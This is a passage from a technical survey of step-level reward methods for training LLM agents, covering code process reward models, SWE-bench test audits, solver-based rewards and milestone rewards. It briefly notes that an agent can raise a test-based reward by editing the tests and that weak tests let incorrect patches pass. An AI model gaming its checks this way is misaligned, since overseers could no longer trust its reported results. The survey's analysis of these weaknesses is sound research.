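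The execution results made a large difference. A PRM trained in the usual way, on thoughts alone with all-or-nothing labels, was no better than random rewards at choosing among programs. Choosing from up to 16 GPT-4o-mini programs per problem, CodePRM solved 54, 52 and 23 out of 100 problems at the three difficulty levels of APPS, a programming benchmark, while Math-Shepherd's mathematics PRM solved 37, 37 and 21. However, the main experiments omit the obvious baseline of choosing the program that passes the most public tests, so they don't show how much the trained scorer adds to the test results it receives.

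CodePRM can't score a partial program, so Zhang and colleagues argue that it isn't a process reward model in the usual sense. This limitation matters less for an agent that revises working software, because the agent usually has a whole program to run after each edit.

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, take this further with a method called Outcome-Refining Process Supervision (ORPS). Each step is a complete revision of the program, and the method needs no trained PRM:

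1. The model reasons about the current program and writes several revised versions.
2. Software runs each version on unit tests and measures such things as running time and code complexity.
3. The same model reads the results, writes a critique and gives the reasoning a score.
4. The search keeps the versions with the highest combined score, α × (model's score) + β × (measured score), and repeats.

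On LBPP, a set of 162 competitive programming problems, ORPS raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's success rate to 59.9%, compared with 40.1% for a single attempt with written reasoning and 53.1% for best-of-N. The success rate fell to 43.8% when ORPS ran without execution results, but only to 55.6% without written reasoning, so most of the benefit came from running the code.

In these experiments the model wrote its own tests. When Yu and colleagues supplied the benchmark's tests instead, the score rose from 59.9% to 77.8%. Part of this gain probably comes from searching against the same tests used for the final grade, but weak self-written tests also seem to limit the method. On MBPP, a set of simpler problems, ORPS scored 76.7% with self-written tests, below both best-of-N (82.9%) and a single attempt (79.0%), and 94.9% with the benchmark's tests.

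The ORPS and CodePRM papers agree that a scorer of code needs execution results, but they leave open whether it needs special training. In the ORPS paper, Yu and colleagues conclude that execution results and self-critique can replace a trained PRM. With 100 model calls per problem, ORPS solved 64.2% of LBPP, while the same search guided by a PRM trained on human-checked steps solved 42.0%. But that PRM scored individual lines of reasoning, and the untrained model also did much worse when it scored lines (38.3%) than when it scored executed programs (59.9%), so the gap may not be due to training. In the CodePRM experiments, a trained scorer given execution results beat a prompted GPT-4o-mini that was also given them.

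### Rewarding the change in tests passed

The third route needs no scorer. A program runs the tests after each edit and rewards the change in the share that pass:

reward for edit *t* = (tests passed after *t* − tests passed before *t*) / total tests.

Each edit an agent makes can be rewarded by the change it causes in the test pass rate, which is a form of reward shaping. Suppose three edits take a suite of ten tests from 2 passes to 6, then 5, then 10. The rewards are +0.4, −0.1 and +0.5. They sum to +0.8, the difference between the final and initial pass rates, so breaking a test and then repairing it earns nothing overall. A reward given only when all tests pass would be 1 for this trajectory and 0 for one that stopped at 6 passes, although both contain the same useful first edit.

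A correct edit can also temporarily reduce the number of passing tests. Suppose six of ten tests pass, and the other four fail because the program stores prices as fractions of a pound, which causes rounding errors. The right fix is to store prices in whole pence. The agent first changes the central price class, which breaks all the code that still expects pounds, so no tests pass and the reward is −0.6. It then updates that code, all ten tests pass, and the reward is +1.0.

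If training credits each edit only with its own reward, it discourages the first half of the right fix. The change to the price class gets −0.6, while a special case that corrects the rounding in one test would get +0.1. If training instead credits each edit with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, the change to the price class gets −0.6 + 1.0 = +0.4. This works only if the agent finishes the job, because an attempt that runs out of turns halfway leaves the edit at −0.6.

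Another remedy is to reward only new highs in the number of tests passed. The two refactoring edits would then earn 0 and +0.4. But an agent that reached 10 passes and then broke the program would keep its credit, so a developer would still have to score the final result separately. The developer could also run the tests only when the agent declares a change complete.

Counting all tests equally causes another problem in real projects. Most of their tests are regression tests, which already pass and check that existing features keep working. If 98 tests pass before a fix and 2 fail because of the bug, a perfect fix earns only +0.02. A fix that also makes 2 of the passing tests fail earns 0, the same as doing nothing. Scoring the regression tests separately from the tests that fail because of the bug distinguishes that fix from doing nothing, but an agent can still raise either score by editing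 the tests.

*CodePRM* provides some evidence for partial credit. All-or-nothing labels give 0 to a thought whose programs all pass 90% of the tests. When Li and colleagues used pass rates as labels instead, the chosen programs passed more tests on average, but about the same share passed every test. The experiment rewarded the pass rate itself rather than its change, and it trained a scorer rather than a policy.

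### Agents that repair real repositories

In repair tasks such as those in SWE-bench, hidden tests check the agent's final set of code changes, called a patch. An attempt may take dozens of turns, so a single pass or fail result gives little information about any one turn.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, apply the completion route to these tasks. Their method, CRR, restores the repository to an earlier point in an attempt, makes the agent take a different action there and lets it continue to the end. The hidden tests grade both versions, and the original action receives

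advantage = result of the original attempt − result of the alternative,

where a pass is 1 and a fail is 0. For example, if the agent edited the wrong file and failed, while the alternative passed, the edit gets −1. If both attempts pass or both fail, it gets 0.

Replaying every turn would take too much compute, so CRR replays at most four per attempt. It favors turns where the policy was uncertain, and it favors turns that change files over those that only read them. Turns that aren't replayed get the ordinary outcome advantage.

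Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with several methods and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of 500 problems:

| Training signal | Problems solved (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Final tests only (GRPO) | 36.4 | 188 |
| Final tests plus SWE-TRACE, a PRM that scores steps against a rubric | 39.1 | 233 |
| Final tests plus CRR | 41.7 | 321 |

CRR's replays take a lot of computing time, but that extra time doesn't explain the gain. GRPO reached only 36.7% when the team ran it for as long as CRR on the same hardware. CRR and SWE-TRACE together reached 44.9%, which suggests that they supply partly different information. RLEF and Murphy, two other methods that train on execution feedback, scored 33.5% and 35.2% in the team's reproductions, below plain GRPO.

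Another control tested whether CRR helps only because it finds more successful attempts to learn from. With a smaller budget of 48 GPU-hours, GRPO scored 33.3%. Training on the alternative whenever it did better gave 34.4%, and using the same kind of replays to assign credit gave 36.2%. The comparison between attempts therefore seems to help more than the extra successes do.

A single replay is a noisy measure of one action. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time after either the original action or the alternative. The results will still differ in 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of comparisons, giving the original action +1 or −1 by chance. These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts.

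CRR also depends on being able to copy the environment faithfully and with few resources. Its training set included only tasks that gave consistent results over three reruns. In a single-seed test with the smaller budget, CRR's advantage over GRPO disappeared when restoring and replaying states took four times as many resources.

### When the agent has to write the tests

A new bug doesn't come with hidden tests for checking a fix, but an agent can write a reproduction test, which should fail on the buggy program and pass once the bug is fixed. Such tests could supply rewards for tasks without hidden tests, provided that they can distinguish good patches from bad ones.

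*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 449 tasks in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed the generated tests, but 50 of them failed the hidden evaluation. After the agent revised its patches using the generated tests as feedback, 251 passed those tests, of which 64 failed the hidden evaluation. Revision produced a net gain of 8 patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed only the generated ones. With GPT-4o, the net gains were 9 and 13.

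A reward based on those generated tests would have counted all of these changes as progress. An agent that misunderstands the bug can write the same misunderstanding into both the patch and the test. Tests generated from a program's existing behavior can also record the bug as the expected result.

Filtering patches with generated tests can also discard correct ones. In an experiment from SWT-Bench, a benchmark for reproduction tests, 47.8% of the patches that passed the filter were correct by the benchmark's standard, but the filter kept only 20% of all the correct patches.

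*SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) sets a stricter standard. Each task includes several correct and incorrect patches for the same issue, and a generated test suite must reproduce the bug and classify every patch correctly. The best configuration reproduced the bug on 59.3% of tasks but met the full standard on only 9.2%. The second figure depends on how many patches each task includes, and the official tests determine which patches count as correct. Still, the gap suggests that reproducing a bug is much easier than writing tests that grade patches reliably.

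### How often are the official tests wrong?

Dai and colleagues thought incorrect code was unlikely to pass all of a problem's unit tests. That may be reasonable for short programming exercises, but audits of SWE-bench have found many incorrect patches that pass the tests.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches from three systems that had passed the benchmark's selected tests. Wu and colleagues found that 68 of them (7.8%) failed when they ran all the developers' tests. They also generated inputs on which a patch might behave differently from the developers' fix, and found suspicious differences in 260 patches. People inspected 77 of those and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. A difference from the developers' fix is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it often doesn't settle whether a patch is wrong.

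*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a higher rate with stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified. In one task, a database client had to convert a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

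The opposite error is also common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The report divides most of these into two groups:

- **Narrow tests** (35.5% of the problems) demand a particular implementation. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, although the problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix without it fails.
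- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check features that the description doesn't request. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests also cover two others.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so the overall rate is at least about 16%. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

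A narrow test, such as one that requires a name the task doesn't specify, gives a correct fix a reward of 0. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails for that reason, the policy learns nothing from the task. If one attempt happens to use the required name, training reinforces the guess.

Weak tests can do more harm to step labels than to final rewards. Suppose a program's opening contains a fatal error, but 2% of its completions still pass the tests. The final reward is wrong for those 2%. Dai and colleagues' rule labels the opening correct if any of 20 completions passes, so the step label is wrong with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

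### What do better tests achieve?

SWE-ABS strengthens a test suite in two stages. It first generates tests for code that the official fix affects but the existing tests don't run. A language model then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the original tests, and SWE-ABS adds tests to catch any of these patches that the expanded suite still misses. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 2% for UTBoost, an earlier method. The top agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.8% to 62.2%.

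Stronger tests can also be too strict. The SWE-ABS researchers checked all 500 problems by hand and found that new tests for 53 of them depended on details of the official fix. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Yu and colleagues describe the rejected patches as incorrect, but the 19.8% is better read as an estimate than as an exact error rate because it still relies partly on tests derived from one accepted solution.

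Checking the software that runs the tests is an easier improvement. UTBoost found errors in how the benchmark read its test logs, and Wu and colleagues report that fixing these errors changed the verdicts on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches without adding any tests.

Running more tests on a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number accepted or leave it unchanged. The effect on an agent that is still working is harder to predict, because extra tests can guide it toward a better fix or use up time it needs to find one. In research on older repair programs, for example, a tool called Opad checked for crashes and memory errors and rejected 321 of 427 patches labeled as overfitting to their tests. When its developers built these checks into a repair system, the system correctly fixed only one more bug.

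## What can changes in the environment's state show?

Tests suit tasks that produce a program. An agent that changes bookings or operates a phone produces no program to test, but software can inspect what its actions change, such as the rows of a database. Each such change is a state transition from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁ in the agent's loop.

To assess a state transition, developers can compare copies of the database made before and after each call. They can also check whether the new state meets a milestone, an intermediate condition on the way to the goal. A third option is to use an oracle, a solver or reference that identifies which actions are good in a given state.

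### Finding the harmful change

Suppose the customer in the flight example would have kept the old flight on learning that the ticket was not refundable. The correct final database is then the original one, and a comparison after each step gives:

| Step | Change in the database | Differences from the correct final state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the booking | None | 0 |
| 2. Look up the refund policy | None | 0 |
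| 3. Cancel the booking | The old booking becomes "canceled" | 1 |
| 4. Book the new date | A new paid booking appears | 2 |
| 5. Promise a refund | None | 2 |

A reward for reducing the number of differences gives −1 to both the cancellation and the new booking. The agent could still cancel the new ticket for a full refund because it is less than 24 hours old, but it can't get the old fare back. If the program instead checks whether the correct final state is still reachable, the result changes from yes to no at step 3, which identifies the cancellation as the harmful change.

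This depends on knowing the correct final state. If the customer had agreed to give up the old fare, the database state that steps 3 and 4 produce would be correct. The transitions would be identical, and only the conversation would show that the customer had consented.

### Using a solver to judge each move

In some environments, software can work out which moves are good from any state. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, turned solvers for three puzzle games into step rewards. Their method, VPR, asks the solver for the set of actions it considers equally good in the current state and scores the policy's action by a simple rule:

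- **+1** if the action is in that set.
- **0** if the action is legal but not in the set.
- **−1** if the action is illegal or the software can't parse it.

Each game has its own oracle:

- **Sokoban** is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A breadth-first search finds *D*(*s*), the number of moves in the shortest solution from state *s*. A move earns +1 if it leads to a state *s*′ with *D*(*s*′) = *D*(*s*) − 1, so all equally short routes get full marks.
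- **Sudoku** has a unique solution, which the oracle knows. It gives +1 for correctly filling a cell whose digit the current grid forces or, if there is no such cell, one of the cells with the fewest remaining options. Other correct digits earn 0. A wrong digit earns −1, like an illegal move.
- **Minesweeper** hides its mines from the oracle as well as from the player. The oracle counts the mine layouts that fit the visible numbers and calculates the probability of a mine in each cell. It gives +1 for revealing a certainly safe cell or flagging a certain mine. If neither is available, it gives +1 for revealing a cell with the lowest risk.

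The Minesweeper oracle scores the decision rather than its result. If the safest available cell has a one-in-five chance of hiding a mine and does hide one, choosing it still earns +1 because it was the best choice given what the player could see. A reward based only on the next state would penalize that move.

During training, the policy generates four candidate responses at each state. VPR scores only the action in each response, not the reasoning, so persuasive wording doesn't raise the reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward. If the four rewards are +1, +1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.25 and the results are +0.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −1.25, which VPR rescales across the training batch. If all four rewards are equal, VPR skips the group.

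The software then carries out one of the highest-scoring candidates, chosen at random, and the next group starts from the resulting state. All four candidates still contribute to training. Each action gets credit only for its immediate reward, because that reward already reflects the solver's look-ahead.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on each game. These are the percentages of games solved:

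| Game | Before training | GRPO on final results | VPR | The oracle itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2 | 12.2 | 28.4 | 100.0 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 29.0 | 80.6 | 100.0 |
| Minesweeper | 0.2 | 4.2 | 32.6 | 78.6 |

VinePPO, which estimates the value of steps from Monte Carlo continuations, did worse than GRPO in all three games. Each figure is an average of five evaluation runs of 100 games. All five runs tested the same trained model, so the spread among them doesn't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

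The comparison with GRPO is also not perfectly matched. Both methods began each update with 256 responses. VPR generated four candidates in each of 64 games, and GRPO generated eight attempts at each of 32 games. The team did not match total rollout compute after the first decision, so one method could have generated more training data than the other.

Besides its rewards, VPR benefits from carrying out the best of four candidates, which steers training toward promising states that the policy might not reach alone. On Sokoban, a version without the four-way comparison or the steering still solved 22.6% of games, compared with 12.2% for GRPO. This suggests that most of the gain comes from the oracle's judgments.

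Those judgments have to be accurate. Swapping the +1 and 0 labels of legal Sokoban moves at random 20% of the time cut success from 28.4% to 14.6%, and swapping them 40% of the time cut it to 16.8%. The difference between 14.6% and 16.8% is probably noise, since more corruption should not help, but both levels removed most of VPR's lead over GRPO. Even the best judge on AgentProcessBench disagreed with the human labels on almost 20% of steps, although its errors, unlike these swaps, were not random.

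A solver that can grade moves can also demonstrate them, so a developer could train the policy to imitate the solver instead. Yuan and colleagues show in an appendix that, for a simplified oracle that marks each action 1 or 0, the first training update from step rewards is the same as imitating only the policy's own actions that the oracle approves. They did not compare VPR with direct imitation of the solver, so their results show that training with the solver's information works better than training on final results alone, but not that step rewards are the best way to use that information.

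Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. The team trained another model on mathematics and all three games. It averaged 52.8% on seven general reasoning benchmarks when the games used VPR rewards, 51.3% when they used GRPO, and 49.3% when it was trained on mathematics alone. On ALFWorld, VPR reached 16.1% and GRPO 11.0%. On WebShop, VPR raised the partial-credit score from 32.8% to 42.0%, but the model completed only 1.3% of the purchases correctly.

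### Replacing the solver with an expert model

No solver exists for customer service, so on τ²-bench Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, as an approximate oracle. At each state the trained agent reached, this model proposed three actions. The agent's action earned +1 if it matched any of them, 0 if it was valid but matched none, and −1 if it was invalid. Tool calls had to match exactly after standardization, while another language model compared messages by meaning.

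In the flight example, canceling immediately would get a reward of 0 because the call is valid. Its advantage would still be negative if another candidate action, such as asking the customer first, matched one of the expert's proposals.

The team trained Qwen3-8B on airline and retail tasks and tested it on other tasks from those domains, as well as on telecom tasks. Each task had three trials. The figures are percentages:

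| Test | Before training | GRPO | VPR with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, average success (23 tasks) | 26.1 | 34.8 | 46.4 |
| Retail, average success (53 tasks) | 41.5 | 43.4 | 55.3 |
| Telecom, average success (114 tasks) | 20.2 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Telecom, solved in all three trials | 7.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

VPR did much better than GRPO in the domains it trained on, though the airline test is small. Its gains transferred weakly to telecom, where average success rose by only 2.3 points and the number of tasks solved in all three trials fell from eight to five. GRPO lowered both telecom measures, while VPR mostly avoided such declines.

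The expert could see the customer's hidden scenario, the evaluation criteria and the reference actions for the task, which would all be missing in ordinary use. The team also trained only on tasks that the expert had solved in all four trials. The scoring compared actions with the expert's proposals and didn't check what those actions did to the database. The experiment is therefore good evidence for tailoring reference actions to the agent's current state, but it doesn't show that a model can fill the expert's role without seeing the answers.

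### Step labels from planning problems

A solver can also produce training data for a process reward model, which can then judge steps where no solver is available. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) did this with problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). PDDL formally defines each action's preconditions and effects, so software can calculate the state that follows any action.

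The program starts from a problem's initial state and samples several random actions, including impossible ones. It grades each action and translates it into an English reasoning step. It then takes the first action of an optimal plan found by the Fast Downward planner, and repeats the process from the new state until it reaches the goal.

There are five grades. In the earlier example of archiving a report and backing up the files, suppose the agent has just unlocked the report.

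| Possible next action | Category | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the report from a backup that doesn't exist yet | Not executable | 0 |
| Delete the report | Dead end: the goal is now unreachable | 0.25 |
| Log out, which means logging in again before doing anything else | Backtracking | 0.5 |
| Run the backup, which locks the report again | Valid but suboptimal | 0.75 |
| Move the report to the archive | Optimal | 1 |

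Deleting the report gets a higher reward than attempting an impossible restore. That order may suit a puzzle, but it should be reversed for an agent with real tools, because a deletion can be permanent and an impossible call usually does no harm. On the same scale, the wrongful cancellation in the flight example would get 0.25 and a misspelled tool name would get 0. The dataset also has few examples of the mistakes that matter most for agents, those that lead to dead ends, because most of its planning problems remain solvable from almost any state.

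The method produced about 985,000 labeled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 domains, including block stacking, deliveries and Sokoban. It needs no human annotators or sampling from language models. Pisano and Navigli trained PRMs on a mix of these steps and existing mathematics data, then measured how well the PRMs found the first error in a solution. The table gives F1 scores without and with the planning data. MR-Ben is a benchmark of reasoning in several subjects, and Rooms is a planning domain that they kept out of training.

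| Starting point | ProcessBench (mathematics) | MR-Ben, other subjects | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 | 25.7 → 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd data | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 | 0.0 → 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, already a strong PRM | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 | 17.3 → 90.3 |

The planning data helped most with unfamiliar planning problems, but they also improved judgments in subjects such as biology, medicine and physics. In mathematics, they helped a weak PRM far more than a strong one, and they lowered the PRM800K model's score on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, from 53.2 to 51.6. Pisano and Navigli suggest that training a PRM to check preconditions also helps it detect invalid assumptions in ordinary text.

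Some of the improvement may come from more data, since the mixed training sets in the first two rows were twice as large as the originals. A PRM trained only on planning data did worse on most benchmarks than PRMs trained on natural-language solutions, probably because the English in the planning data came from templates. All these tests used written reasoning, so it is unclear whether training on planning data would help a PRM judge real tool calls.

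### Comparing actions from the same state

Researchers can also compare actions without a solver if several attempts happen to pass through the same state. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method based on this idea. Agents often revisit the same web page or room, especially when they make mistakes. After a group of attempts has finished, GiGPO finds the states that recur and compares the actions the agent took there.

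It values each action by the reward that followed, with a discount for delay:

*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ is at most 1. An action's step advantage is its *R*ₜ minus the average for all actions taken from the same state. One version of GiGPO also divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose two attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it, earning a reward of 1. In the second, it clicks "next page" and never finds the product. With γ = 0.9, the comparison is:

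| Action on the results page | *R*ₜ | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 0.9 | +0.36 |
| Open the second item | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Click "next page" | 0 | −0.54 |

GRPO would give both clicks in the successful attempt the same advantage, while GiGPO ranks the click on the right item above the click on the wrong one. But the click on the wrong item still gets a positive advantage, because GiGPO scores an action by what happened after it, including the agent's recovery from the mistake.

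Its total advantage is the ordinary advantage for the whole attempt plus the step advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised success from 77.6% under GRPO to 90.2% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop, averaged over three training runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 13.3 points on ALFWorld and 10.6 on WebShop. The grouping and arithmetic added about half a second to a training iteration of roughly six minutes.

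These environments suit the method well. More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld recurred during training. If no state recurs, every step advantage is zero and GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. This may happen on a live website or a computer terminal, where even a changed advertisement or timestamp prevents a match. Feng and colleagues suggest matching states by similarity instead. *STAPO* (2026) does this for free text but requires exact matches for structured observations.

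Looser matching can put very different decisions in the same group. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that attempts may reach the same state after making different progress. For instance, two airline agents may have identical databases, but only one has read the refund policy.

The flight example shows how hard it can be to define a match. The database doesn't change until the cancellation, so matching on the database alone would put every lookup, every question to the customer and the cancellation in one group. Matching on the whole conversation would rarely find a match after the first few turns, because the simulated customer words its replies differently each time.

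### Milestones on phones and computers

Milestones reward an agent for reaching useful intermediate points, even if the agent later fails the task. For a phone task such as adding a contact, the milestones might be opening the contacts app, tapping "add", entering the details and saving. Writing milestones by hand for every task takes time, and a fixed list can penalize an agent that finds a shortcut.

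*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called ADMIRE. (A GUI is a graphical user interface, the screens and buttons of a phone or computer.) When an attempt succeeds, GPT-4o summarizes its essential steps as a list of milestones. If a later attempt finds a better route, GPT-4o revises the list. During training, the agent has to reach the milestones in order.

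In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward. In a failed attempt, every step earns *k*/*K*, where *k* is the number of milestones reached and *K* is the total. Steps that reach a milestone also earn a bonus. For example, if an agent reaches two of the four contact milestones and then gets lost, every step earns 0.5, including its pointless taps. This partial credit helps distinguish better failures from worse ones, but only the bonus distinguishes steps within the same failure. ADMIRE adds the milestone reward, with an initial weight of 0.3, to the reward for the final result.

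The team trained agents on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in real phone apps. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Reward during training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 32.8 |
| Final result | 26.7 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o's judgment of each step | 27.5 | 36.2 |
| Fixed milestones written by people | 28.4 | 41.4 |
| ADMIRE | 31.0 | 44.0 |

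ADMIRE did best with both models, but it beat the final-result reward by only about five tasks and human-written milestones by about three. It also can't help with a task until an attempt succeeds. By the end of training, 7.3% of tasks, presumably the hardest, still had no milestones.

ADMIRE judges whether a phone agent has reached a milestone by using a small model to compare a text description of the agent's action with the text of the next milestone. It does not inspect the phone's state, although the paper describes milestones as key state transitions. In a test on 500 pairs, about half of them true matches, the small model was right 81.3% of the time and took 11 seconds. GPT-4o was right 85.4% of the time but took 780 seconds.

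Matching text can give credit for an action that had no effect. If the agent taps "save" and the app rejects the phone number, the action's text still matches the milestone. A stricter check would look for the new entry in the phone's contacts database. On a desktop computer, it could check that a file exists in the right folder. AndroidWorld already uses such programs to check final results, but someone has to write them for each intermediate milestone.

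### Scoring with and without the next state

When nobody has written a check for an action's result, a language model can read the result and infer whether the action helped. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built around this kind of evidence. The result may be a tool's output, a new screen or a user's reply. A passing test suggests success, an error message suggests failure, and a repeated question suggests that the first answer was unhelpful.

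A scoring model rates each step +1, 0 or −1 several times, based on the action and the next state. The step's reward is the average rating plus the result of the whole task. For example, if the task succeeds (a result of 1) and the ratings are +1, +1 and 0, the reward is about 1.67. The system also turns specific corrections from users into hints for training.

Adding the votes to the final result raised a tool-calling agent's score from 0.19 to 0.25 and a desktop agent's from 0.31 to 0.33. This evidence is limited because the tool-calling agent was scored on a single mathematics competition and the desktop agent on tasks it had trained on. Wang and colleagues compared actions taken at the same step number rather than grouping similar states as GiGPO does, because terminal states are hard to match. However, the third action in one attempt may be taken in a completely different situation from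 the third action in another.

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, scores a web-browsing agent's proposed actions without carrying them out. The agent first attempts tasks on live websites, and the system saves the states it visits. The agent then proposes several actions for each saved state. A scoring model receives the task, the action history, the proposed action and the current screenshot with the click target marked. It predicts whether the action would help and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

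This avoids slow and possibly harmful interaction with live sites. For example, an airline agent could consider canceling a booking many times without actually canceling it. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, PRO-CUA raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 27.5% to 42.4%. The main comparison, a rule that rewarded actions for matching those in successful attempts, reached 34.7%. On two other web benchmarks, PRO-CUA scored higher than the rule on one (34.7% to 27.8%) and slightly lower on the other (28.8% to 29.9%).

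Much of the scoring model's lead over the rule on WebVoyager came from having more states to learn from. The rule only works when there is a successful attempt to copy, while the scoring model can also judge actions proposed at states from failed attempts. When He and colleagues restricted both to states from successful attempts, the scoring model's lead fell from 7.7 points to about 2. A small scoring model that approved over 70% of actions worked as well as GPT-5-mini, which approved about half, because comparing actions within a group partly cancels out a scoring model's leniency.

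In the flight example, the two scorers could miss the wrongful cancellation for different reasons. OpenClaw-RL's scorer could catch it if the tool's output included "refund due: £0", but not if the output was only "success". If the airline agent worked through web pages, PRO-CUA's scorer would judge the cancellation before it happened, using only the current screenshot. The purchase date appeared on an earlier page, so the scorer might have no evidence of the agent's mistake. The papers used different models and tasks, so their results don't show how much access to the next state improves a scorer's judgment.

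### What a transition leaves out

Gathering information often changes nothing in the environment. The two lookups in the flight example don't change the database, so a state comparison gives them the same score as doing nothing. It would also give no credit for asking the customer whether to go ahead, which was the best available step. One remedy is to count what the agent has learned as part of the state. The Minesweeper oracle does this by computing what follows from the visible numbers, and FactAgent does something similar by rewarding additions to its store of facts.

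Delayed effects cause a different error, because a before-and-after comparison attributes every change to the latest action. Suppose an agent schedules a backup and then renames some files. If the backup starts and locks the files during the renaming, the comparison attributes the lock to the renaming instead of the scheduling. A harmful action may also have no visible effect until the task is over. When the airline's agent promises a refund, the customer might reply "Great, thanks!", which a scorer would count as success, and nobody notices until weeks later that the refund is missing. VPR's Sokoban solver can take later consequences into account, but only because it has a complete model of the game.

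A comparison also misses any change outside the data it covers. Canceling a booking may release the seat to another passenger and trigger an email to the customer, but a copy of the bookings table would show neither. An agent could also send a customer's details to an outside service without altering the airline's database. Puzzle games and formal planning problems have no such hidden side effects, because their software records the entire state. The success of state comparisons in those settings is therefore weak evidence that they will catch the harm an agent can do in a real system.

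## How is a step scored when no direct check exists?

In the flight example, looking up the booking passes every check on the call and doesn't change the database, so neither the tool-call record nor a comparison of states shows whether the step helped. An indirect test is whether the agent is more likely to succeed after the step than before it. This test requires only a way to tell whether the task succeeded.

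The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the probability that the current policy completes the task from there. To estimate it, a developer runs *k* continuations from that state and counts the successes:

estimated *V*(*s*) = successful continuations / *k*

credit for a step = estimated *V* after the step − estimated *V* before it.

Suppose the airline's agent handles the request properly in 4 of 8 continuations from the start, 5 of 8 after looking up the booking, 6 of 8 after reading the refund policy, and none after canceling. Each lookup earns +0.125 and the cancellation earns −0.75. The new booking and the promise of a refund earn 0 because the success rate was already zero. The credit also depends on how the agent acts afterward, so a lookup earns nothing if the agent doesn't know what to do with the information.

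### The cost of continuing from every step

In a ten-step task with eight continuations after each step, nine steps remain after the first step, eight after the second, and so on down to none after the last. One continuation from each point therefore takes 45 steps in total, and eight from each take 8 × 45 = 360, on top of the ten steps of the original attempt. In general, running *k* continuations after each step of a *T*-step task takes *k* × *T*(*T* − 1)/2 further steps, so a 50-step task with eight continuations per step needs 9,800.

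The estimates are also noisy. Their standard error is √(*V*(1 − *V*)/*k*), which is about 0.18 when the chance of success is 50% and *k* is 8. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.25. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, that error is 2.5 times the effect. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 200 continuations per step, or 9,000 further steps for the ten-step task.

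VinePPO estimates step advantages this way for written reasoning. This kind of noise may be one reason VinePPO did worse than GRPO on the puzzle games in the VPR experiments.

*AgentPro* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser label for agents. It runs three continuations from each step and marks the step good if any succeeds, the same rule Math-Shepherd uses for its hard labels. In one household task, an agent that has to examine a mug under a desk lamp opens a drawer that contains only a CD. The step still counts as good because two of the three continuations succeed.

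A PRM trained on these labels then picked the best of four attempts at each task for further training. After that training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.9% on ALFWorld and 52.7% on WebShop, compared with 34.1% and 40.7% for the best of four prompting methods. Those methods don't train the model, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of step labels from the benefit of training. On 100 HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 32% with one continuation per step to 39% with three and 42% with seven.

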